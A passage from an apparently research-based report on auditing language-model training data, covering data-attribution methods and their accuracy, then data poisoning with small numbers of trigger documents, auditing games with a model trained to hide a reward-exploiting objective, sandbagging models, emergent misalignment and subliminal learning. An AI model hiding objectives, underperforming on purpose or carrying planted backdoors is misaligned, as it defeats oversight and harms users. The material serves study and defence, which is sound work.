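A negative effect means that the model predicts x less well without z, so z had made x more likely.

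Nobody can run this test on every document. Open-1B's corpus has 332.2 million documents, and an ordinary training run of that size takes about 4,700 GPU-hours, so testing them all would take about 1.6 trillion GPU-hours. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate the results without retraining the model for every document.

Randomness in training also makes attribution difficult. Two models trained on the same text differ if they start from different random weights or read the text in a different order, and this difference may be larger than the effect of a single document. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that most attribution methods therefore predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Someone investigating a particular model, however, wants to know what affected that model. To address this, they fix every random choice and vary only the data. Open-1B would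 suit this method well, since its developers made the whole training run exactly repeatable. An auditor could give one document zero weight and leave everything else unchanged.

All of these methods depend on disclosure of the training data, because an auditor can't remove a document they don't have. Most also need the model's weights, and some need the checkpoints or the order of the training data. Licensing makes no difference. Using a smaller model greatly reduces the compute required, but has little effect on the accuracy of the less compute-intensive methods.

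### The influence function

Most attribution methods start from a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s and that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. The formula estimates what would happen if a training example counted very slightly more, which is easier to work out than the effect of removing the example.

Let θ stand for the weights, N for the number of training examples and L(zᵢ, θ) for the loss on example i. Training looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss R(θ) as small as possible. Now give one example, zₖ, a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise

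R(θ) + ε L(zₖ, θ)

At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zₖ, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(zₖ, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zₖ, θ*)

This is how the weights respond. The auditor cares about some behaviour φ, such as the loss on a harmful answer, so the last step is to multiply by the gradient of φ:

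influence of zₖ on φ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₖ, θ*)

The gradient ∇L(zₖ, θ*) gives how the loss on the example would change if each weight rose slightly. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the opposite direction. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. One example shifts the weights very little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, and much further in directions where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this difference. The last term, ∇φ(θ*), measures how much the behaviour depends on each weight.

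Every example starts with a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N. The predicted change in φ is the influence multiplied by −1/N.

### Four numbers by hand

A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, which should be as close as possible to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 4.

To estimate the effect of removing 10, we first compute the gradient of its loss, which is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H is 1. The behaviour is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. The influence of 10 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, and multiplying by −1/4 gives a predicted change of −1.5. The formula predicts that the estimate will fall from 4 to 2.5, but it actually falls to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

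| Number removed | Predicted estimate | True estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 |

The prediction is off because the formula assumes the mean keeps changing at the same rate as the weight on 10 falls to zero. The rate actually increases, because the remaining numbers make up a growing share of the mean. For a mean, the predicted change is always (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is three quarters here and 99.9 per cent with a thousand numbers. All four predictions are too small, but they are in the right order.

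It is harder to estimate the effect of removing a group of examples. The usual practice is to add up the individual effects, which for removing 3 and 10 together gives a mean of 4 + 0.25 − 1.5 = 2.75. The true mean is 1.5. Removing 3 on its own raises the mean, but once 10 is gone, 3 is the largest number left, so removing it lowers the mean. Documents that repeat or contradict each other can interact in the same way.

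### Approximations for language models

The Hessian, H, has one entry for every pair of weights. For Open-1B's 1.6 billion weights, that is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries, which would take about 10 exabytes to store, and the matrix must then be inverted. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, which it usually doesn't for language models. Away from a minimum, H may have no inverse, so researchers add a small constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping.

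EK-FAC, one of the more accurate approximations, handles each layer separately. It builds the layer's part of H from two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this replaces 5.6 trillion entries with about 10 million. But each new batch of questions requires recomputing the gradient of every training example.

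TRAK avoids the repetition by random projection. It multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. The dot product of two short lists is close to that of the full gradients. A researcher computes the short lists once and stores them. TRAK uses GᵀG + λI in place of the Hessian, where G is the matrix whose rows are the short lists. Longer lists give better estimates but need more storage. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the lists further and applies its method to the 3.8 million examples used to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. The files for the most accurate version took up 1,335 GiB.

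Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the output's gradient. TracIn sums these products over several checkpoints. LESS, another widely used version, first rescales the gradients and ignores their length, so an example can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

### Routes that avoid the Hessian

Datamodels, which Ilyas and others proposed in 2022, rely on retraining. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts each model's output from which examples were in its subset. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one example. The method is sound but requires training a great many models.

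STRIDE, a method from Dagli and colleagues, reduces that computation. It also begins with overlapping random subsets, but instead of retraining on each one, it learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activity that makes the model better at predicting that subset. The researcher applies each adjustment, records how the loss on the output being studied changes, and solves for the smallest set of examples that would explain the pattern. In the largest setting, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million examples. The method can only work if a few examples account for most of an output, and Dagli and colleagues report that this is generally true. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave a faulty proof that √2 is irrational, and STRIDE traced the proof's structure to proofs about √3 and the cube root of 3. That explanation is plausible, though it relies on the adjustments as a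 substitute for retraining.

Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting H by sampling many slightly different sets of weights around the trained ones. A training example counts as influential if its loss and the behaviour of interest tend to rise and fall together across the samples. In their slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the current limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens. Open-1B was trained on 8,000 times that many tokens.

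To find the training texts that influenced an output, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train one copy of the model a little towards that output and another copy away from it. They then look for the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies. They assume that training on the output affects the loss on a text about as much as training on the text would affect the loss on the output.

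*Concept Influence* (2026) lets φ be any differentiable measure of behaviour, including one computed from the activity of a middle layer, so an auditor can trace a trait rather than a particular sentence. A developer could also build traceability into the model by training separate modules on separate sources. Switching off a module would then remove the direct effect of its source, but would not show the effects of individual documents within that source.

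### Scoring an estimate against retrained models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing data. The researcher

1. draws M random subsets of the training data, S₁ to S_M, each leaving out the same share, often 1 or 5 per cent;
2. trains a model on each subset and records its loss on a chosen test example, f(Sᵢ);
3. uses the attribution method to predict each of those losses, f̂(Sᵢ);
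4. computes the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the two lists, and averages the result over many test examples.

LDS = ρ( [f̂(S₁), …, f̂(S_M)], [f(S₁), …, f(S_M)] )

A score of 1 means that the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, a method with an LDS of 0.39 will correctly predict which of two retrained models chosen at random has the higher loss about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

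### The exact answer and its cheaper substitutes

Ilyas and Engstrom showed that near-perfect scores are possible. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of the training run to find exactly how the weight of each example affected the result, without using the inverse Hessian. They tested it on Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model. With a random 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

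Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, used the same approach on a language model of 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages, and got a score of 0.995. They checked the estimates against 300 retrained models at each level of removal. The score held when they removed 5 per cent of the passages, but on an image classifier it fell from 0.91 to 0.78, as one would expect when a linear estimate is used beyond the range where it is accurate.

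Measuring each output separately requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues found that one pass can measure a weighted mixture of outputs, and used this to spread a fixed number of passes over many outputs. For 500 outputs, the LDS was 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50.

The methods that need less computation do about that well at best. Li, Le and colleagues compared several of them on GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, using about 233,000 passages from Wikipedia. LoGRA and TrackStar are projection methods related to TRAK. RepSim doesn't use gradients. It ranks training texts by how closely the model's internal activity on them resembles its activity on the output.

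| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| RepSim | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

They also removed single examples from a set of 1,024, retraining with 50 random seeds to average out chance. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. These scores are low for a model that is tiny by current standards.

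EK-FAC looks much better here than in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B, perhaps partly because their test asks for predictions about one particular model, which is harder than predicting an average.

### How far the checks reach

Researchers have applied these methods to models far larger than those on which they can check them. In the best-known case, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They retrained none of these models and instead compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the finished model would shift if it trained a little further with one example upweighted while staying close to its current weights and outputs. Agreement shows that EK-FAC approximates that calculation well, but not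 that removing the example from the start would have had the estimated effect.

Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models, so their results concern which texts made the model able to give a response, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. The assistant whose answers they traced was also larger than any of the four models.

For OLMo-3-7B and the larger Apertus, Li, Le and colleagues used a quick substitute for retraining, the tail-patch score. They train the model for one more step on the examples that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output's probability rises. With the examples LoRIF ranked highest, it rose by 0.99 percentage points on the OLMo model and 0.39 on Apertus, compared with 0.55 and 0.18 for LoGRA. These results favour LoRIF over LoGRA, but training on a text again at the end does not test the effect of leaving it out of training.

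The next table gives the largest model in these studies on which each method has an LDS.

| Method | Largest model it ran on | Largest model with an LDS | Data in that test | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 2 billion | 2 billion | Three fine-tuning datasets | 0.97 |
| EK-FAC | 52 billion | 2 billion | Three fine-tuning datasets | No better than chance |
| TRAK | 4 billion | 2 billion | Three fine-tuning datasets | No better than chance |
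| STRIDE | 32 billion | 1.4 billion | A pretraining corpus | Highest of the methods compared |
| LoRIF | 70 billion | 124 million | 233,000 passages | 0.34 |

In this table, only the STRIDE test covers the pretraining of a model with more than a billion parameters. Berdoz and colleagues tested their method on only four outputs of a small model trained on 2 million tokens of old books. They retrained the model from scratch without the examples their method had picked out, and the loss on those outputs rose more than with rival methods.

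### Can the methods find a known culprit?

An auditor may care more about finding the bad data than about predicting losses. Researchers test how well a method finds such data by adding examples to the training set whose effect they think they know.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The mixture undid the safety training. Llama 2 went from complying with 0.2 per cent of harmful requests to over 90 per cent, whereas fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left it at 0.5 per cent. For each harmful answer, the team then checked whether the example that a method ranked first was one of the 20. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways of estimating the inverse Hessian. These are the results for Llama 2:

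| Harmful share of the data | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 25% | 29% | 41% | 53% | 98% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% | 98% |

In the last row, picking an example at random would have been right 8 per cent of the time. Doing much worse than that suggests a systematic bias towards certain harmless examples. The influence methods also often failed to match backdoored answers to training examples with the same trigger. With five different triggers in the data, their accuracy on Llama 2 was between 26 and 43 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for RepSim.

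Li, Zhao and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, most fundamentally, the definition of influence, since a change in the weights need not change behaviour. The MAGIC results count against the last explanation, at least when the behaviour is measured as loss on a test question. When Ilyas and Engstrom computed the effect of upweighting training examples exactly, it predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, so the approximations seem to be the main problem.

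Although RepSim succeeded at finding the planted examples, it scored 0.01 on LDS, which measures something different. The planted examples resembled the harmful requests, so a method that finds similar text was bound to find them. It would be much less useful where the training examples that caused a behaviour don't resemble it.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *DATE-LM* that resemblance can easily mislead. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and scored each method on a scale where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. With Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim scored 0.99. Then they added examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, as developers do in safety training. RepSim's score fell to 0.59, and LESS's fell from 0.63 to 0.37. The score of Wildguard, a classifier that judges whether each example is unsafe, fell only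 from 0.83 to 0.82. Someone looking for unsafe text in a published dataset would do better to use a classifier.

Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting documents, such as replacing Microsoft with Google, so that a search for shared words would fail. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS placed half of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 31 per cent for BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses. No method was best at every task, and for choosing pretraining data, a classifier that rates how educational a page is matched or beat the gradient methods with far less computation.

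### Repeated facts and diluted evidence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative of the newer tests in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, such as the value a fictional function always returns, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. Then they varied one thing at a time.

TRAK and EK-FAC were both less accurate when many documents taught the same fact. When one document taught each fact, TRAK identified the right one about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than 10 per cent of TRAK's top 50 were correct. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question also lowered EK-FAC's score, and reduced TRAK's almost to zero however many documents taught each fact. BM25 did well throughout, since each function had a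 unique name to search for. The effect of repetition is a problem for anyone auditing a broad trait, because a model usually picks up a trait from many documents.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the loss. If a model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for the very token that states it, and the gradient there almost vanishes. A document's score then comes mostly from its other, irrelevant tokens. They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds,

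−log( p / (1 − p) )

whose gradient lacks that factor. At p = 0.99, this makes the token count for a hundred times as much. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of by all of them. In the test with 50 documents per fact and misleading wording, the two changes together took the plain gradient dot product from 1 per cent correct to 100.

The new loss was then tested by retraining on an existing benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by 8 per cent with the old loss and 40 per cent with the new one. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30 to 46 per cent. Better engineering could therefore still improve the methods that need less compute a good deal. However, the tests used single-token answers, and a page of bad advice is harder for an auditor to explain.

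### What a small model buys

The estimates are easier to check for small models because retraining them takes less compute. An LDS based on 300 retrained models would take about 280 GPU-hours for models like the smallest in *LinMix*, which have 30 to 100 million parameters. It would take about 70,000 GPU-hours for the paper's 1-billion-parameter test model, and 1.4 million for a model with Open-1B's size and corpus, as much as training Olmo 3. Complete ground truth for pretraining is therefore feasible only for models much smaller than those most people call small. Fine-tuning takes less compute at any size, which is why most of the checks above use it.

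Computing the gradient of every document takes about as much compute as training on the corpus once. At $2 a GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $9,400 for Open-1B and $12 million for Apertus 1.0. A smaller corpus lowers this cost as much as a proportionally smaller model does, whatever rule the developer used to restrict the data. Li, Le and colleagues studied only Apertus's fine-tuning data and left full pretraining corpora to future work.

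Methods that need little compute can be inaccurate even on small models, as the scores for GPT2-small show. Accuracy also showed no clear trend with model size in the tests by Jiao and colleagues. In the version without refusals, LESS scored 0.70 on both 1-billion-parameter models and 0.63 on the 8-billion-parameter one, while RepSim did best on the largest model. The models came from different families, so these differences may have little to do with size.

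Small models could make MAGIC, the accurate method, affordable. If it worked on a full pretraining run, explaining one output of a model like Open-1B would take 14,000 to 24,000 GPU-hours, or $28,000 to $47,000. A regulator investigating a serious incident might pay that. For *LinMix*'s 1-billion-parameter model, it would cost closer to $2,000. But nobody has shown that MAGIC works at that scale. It also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which ordinary training often doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but then MAGIC can't account for the text used in those steps.

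### Would a rough ranking be enough?

Defenders of attribution for audits can reply that an auditor seldom needs the exact effect of one document and may only need to know which groups of documents deserve a closer look. The four-number example partly supports this, since every individual prediction was too small but the order was right. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces a loss of safety back to training data, omits the curvature correction because it uses the scores only for ranking.

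It is doubtful that leaving out the Hessian keeps the documents in the same order. In a model with millions of weights, the Hessian changes how much each direction counts, so it can reorder the documents, although it couldn't in a model with one weight, where it is a single number. LDS, which measures ranking, fell from 0.31 to 0.06 in the comparison on GPT2-small when the method left out the curvature.

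It would also be reassuring if different methods agreed, but Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found little agreement between those based on gradients, internal activity, text similarity and shared words. Their paper, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. They argue that the methods agree better on which of two documents matters more, and that this explains why they often do equally well in practice. But their pairwise test is close to a restatement of an ordinary rank correlation. It predicts one method's choice from the difference between the other method's two scores, using one adjustable number per output, so its accuracy is about (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. An accuracy of 60 per cent therefore reflects the same weak agreement as a correlation of 0.2.

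Attribution's defenders have a stronger case when the ranking is only a first step. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most toxic and retrained, and the model became safer. Yu and colleagues' retraining followed the same procedure. An auditor who uses attribution to choose examples and retraining to test them doesn't have to trust the scores, and the test is practical with a small model or a fine-tuning set. It can confirm that the chosen examples contributed to a behaviour, but it can't rule out the dataset as a cause, because the ranking may have missed the examples responsible. A ranking also doesn't help someone who needs an amount, such as an author claiming a share of a model's revenue.

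An auditor may not need attribution methods for very large groups of training examples. The Common Pile has 30 sources, and an auditor could measure what each one contributes to a 1-billion-parameter model by training the model 30 times, leaving out a different source each time. This would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, or $14,000, plus some repeat runs to measure the effect of chance, and it would not require approximating a Hessian.

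## Does reading the training data reveal how the model will behave?

Attribution methods trace a trained model's behavior back to its training data. Overseers would often prefer to predict the behavior from the data, before anyone relies on the model. Much of the case for documented models depends on this being possible, because a published corpus is of limited use if people who read it can't tell what sort of model it will produce.

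The best-known evidence that access to the data helps comes from an auditing game, in which one team builds a fault into a model and other teams try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting biases in the model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and trained it not to reveal that objective. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Between them, they studied its behaviour, internal activity and training data. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

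Four teams are too few to separate the effect of the data from differences in skill, luck or other access. Marks and colleagues had also trained the fault in deliberately, so the data was bound to contain traces of it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar exercise with ten models, some of which underperformed on purpose. It concludes that such games give useful insights but no quantitative guarantees.

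In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler (2025) used an AI agent instead of human teams. The agent received a fine-tuning dataset and the model before and after training on it, then gave a risk score. Over more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuned models, the best version caught 56.2 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless cases. If one fine-tuning job in a hundred were hostile, about 36 per cent of its warnings would be right. The agent caught some covert attacks that automatic moderation of the dataset had missed, but it could also test the two models. It struggled with ordinary datasets that slightly weakened a model's safety by accident.

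### How few documents can change a model

Data poisoning is the planting of documents in a training corpus to create a backdoor in the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed stays nearly the same as the corpus grows. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large corpora harder to poison. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on half or twice as many. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus to try to make the model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input.

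The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack with a fixed number of poisoned examples.

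They tested only simple backdoors, such as the gibberish and a switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. They also left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that a more complex backdoor survived clean post-training in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and persisted more strongly in the larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a different kind of poisoning. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. So it is unclear whether having fewer parameters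 protects a model.

### Drawing a poisoned document at random

A small corpus does make poison easier to find. Suppose a corpus of N documents contains k poisoned ones, and an auditor reads n documents at random. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

which reaches 95 per cent when n is about 3N/k. The table assumes that k is 250 and that one person reads a document a minute, eight hours every day.

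| Corpus | Documents | Documents to read for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Commons | 35.78 million | 430,000 | 2.4 years |
| Open-1B's corpus | 332.2 million | 4 million | 23 years |
| OLMo 2's data | 3.2 billion | 38 million | 220 years |

The auditor has to read about 1.2 per cent of each corpus, so the work grows in proportion to the number of documents and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Any rule that restricts the data reduces this work if it leaves fewer documents.

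The figure of 250 poisoned documents is an assumption. Nobody knows how many, if any, these corpora contain, and the number an attacker needs may depend on the behaviour they want to cause. Applying the figure to OLMo 2 is also an extrapolation, because OLMo 2 trained on about 18 times as many tokens as the largest model in the experiment.

An auditor may also draw a poisoned document without recognising it. If the auditor recognises only one in ten, the sample has to be ten times as large. An auditor who would become suspicious only after seeing two similar documents would need to read about 680,000 documents from the German Commons for a 95 per cent chance of drawing two poisoned ones.

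Good records of where the text came from can shorten the search. According to Gienapp and colleagues, 43 per cent of the documents in the German Commons come from web sources such as Wikipedia, its discussion pages and video transcripts. Most of the rest are old newspapers, books and speeches, which are much harder for an outsider to tamper with than a Wikipedia page. If an auditor had good reason to think that any poison was in the web documents, 185,000 random draws from those would be enough. The open licence alone doesn't protect against poisoning, since Wikipedia is openly licensed too.

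### Paying a model to read the whole corpus

Random sampling makes most sense when people have to do the reading. In late 2026 an auditor can pay a language model to read everything. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, at $0.10 per million tokens of input and the much more capable GPT-6 Astra at $10, with discounted rates at half those prices. Google Cloud charges $0.375 for Gemini 3.7 Flash at its batch rate, an introductory price that runs until 31 December 2026. At the full OpenAI prices and the Google batch price, one reading of each corpus would cost:

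| Corpus | Tokens | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Commons | 155 billion | $15,500 | $58,000 | $1.5 million |
| Open-1B's corpus | 400 billion | $40,000 | $150,000 | $4 million |
| OLMo 2's data | 4.6 trillion | $460,000 | $1.7 million | $46 million |

These figures are rough because models split text into tokens differently and the auditor also pays for instructions and answers. At GPT-6 Luna's price, sending 200 tokens of instructions with every document would add about $700 for the German Commons and $64,000 for OLMo 2's data. Even so, having the cheapest of these models read OLMo 2's data would cost about a sixth of what Ai2 spent on training the larger Olmo 3, so the objection that a corpus is too big for anyone to read is much weaker than it was.

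Judging the text is still a problem. Suppose the reading model wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand. A person would then have about 36,000 false alarms to check in the German Commons and 3.2 million in OLMo 2's data. At a minute per document and eight hours a day, that would take 75 days for the German Commons and 18 years for OLMo 2. Any real poison would be hard to spot among the false alarms. A smaller corpus therefore helps considerably, even when a model does the first reading.

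The auditor also has to tell the model what to look for. That is fairly easy for instructions on making a weapon, but much harder when every document looks acceptable and the harm comes from what a model learns from many of them together.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked about topics unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Such broad misbehaviour after training on narrow or seemingly harmless data is called emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it with bad advice in many fields, and even with examples that are individually harmless, such as aesthetic preferences, or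 facts that together suggest a certain kind of person.

Someone who read the insecure code could have reported that it was insecure. It would have taken an unusual auditor to predict the rest.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model picked up something like a villainous character in pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens it. Another is that the model learns from the intention implied by the examples, such as a willingness to harm the person it is helping. If either is right, an auditor should ask what kind of author would have written the data. A third explanation focuses on the training process itself. If that is right, an auditor could not predict the model's behaviour from the data alone.

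To compare cases more carefully, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, with 3,202 prompts, leaving out prompts from the same field as the training data. If r is the rate of some misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure of the change is

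Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This gives the rise as a share of the room there was for it to rise. If deception went from 50 to 75 per cent of answers, Δ would be 0.5. They also trained models on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones, which had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the answers were to blame and not the subject matter. Averaged over the datasets and behaviours, the results were:

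| Model | Parameters | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Training on the same 13 files made Ministral 3 much worse and left Qwen3.8 almost unchanged. An auditor who had read every example but didn't know which model would train on them could not have predicted the outcome. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between the size of the effect and the number of parameters, so their results give no reason to expect a small model to be safer or more predictable.

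Some of the differences may have more ordinary explanations. Ministral 3 lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, and a loss of ability can look like misalignment. The add-on trained with LoRA covered only part of Qwen3.8's unusual design. Each combination was also trained only once.

Knowing how one model reacted to a dataset may not help much in predicting how another will react. Betley and colleagues used eight open-ended questions to detect the problem in their models. On those questions, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, rounded to two decimal places. But in the more detailed test, discrimination had gone up by 0.18. An auditor who expected these models to behave like GPT-4o, and checked with only the eight questions, would have concluded that the data was harmless.

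### A preference passed on through numbers

Insecure code at least has something visibly wrong with it. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through generated data that appears to have nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

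1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

After training, the student model named cats more often than before. Nobody could detect this preference by reading the numbers. An auditor would learn more from a record of which model wrote the numbers and what instructions it was following. Documentation can therefore matter even when reading the text doesn't help, and it matters most for data that another model wrote.

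How worried should an auditor be? Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA's small add-on. For each table of weights W₀, LoRA learns two thin tables, A and B, and uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

where α sets the strength of the add-on and r, the rank, sets its size. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an add-on of rank 8 has about 66,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

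The transmitted preference was strongest at intermediate ranks. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share was 1 per cent at rank 2, 20.8 at rank 8, 50.4 at rank 32 and 10.3 at rank 512. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights.

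The effect also depended on wording the student had seen in training. Every list of numbers had come with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which identifies the model as Qwen and a helpful assistant. The rank-32 student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test included that instruction, and in 12.9 per cent when it didn't. Switching the add-on off only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect in the cases examined.

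This suggests that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, at least for favourite animals in the open-weight models Nief and colleagues studied. The question remains open because Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. If their explanation is right, the risk is lower for a developer who trains all the weights than for the many people who use LoRA, which needs less computing power, to adapt a finished open model on data that another model wrote.

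### Forecasting misalignment before training

An auditor might do better by asking a capable model to read a dataset and predict its effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this with more than 5,000 questions. Each question asks how likely fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset is to make one kind of failure, such as flattery or deception, clearly more common.

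The study covers 17 target models, 16 failure modes and 32 datasets. Ten of the datasets each contain one kind of bad answer in one field, and every example had to pass a safety monitor, so none is blatantly bad. Six contain ordinary questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two collections of real conversations, one of which is part of the Olmo 3 release. In most of these 16, the team replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the conversations with bad examples.

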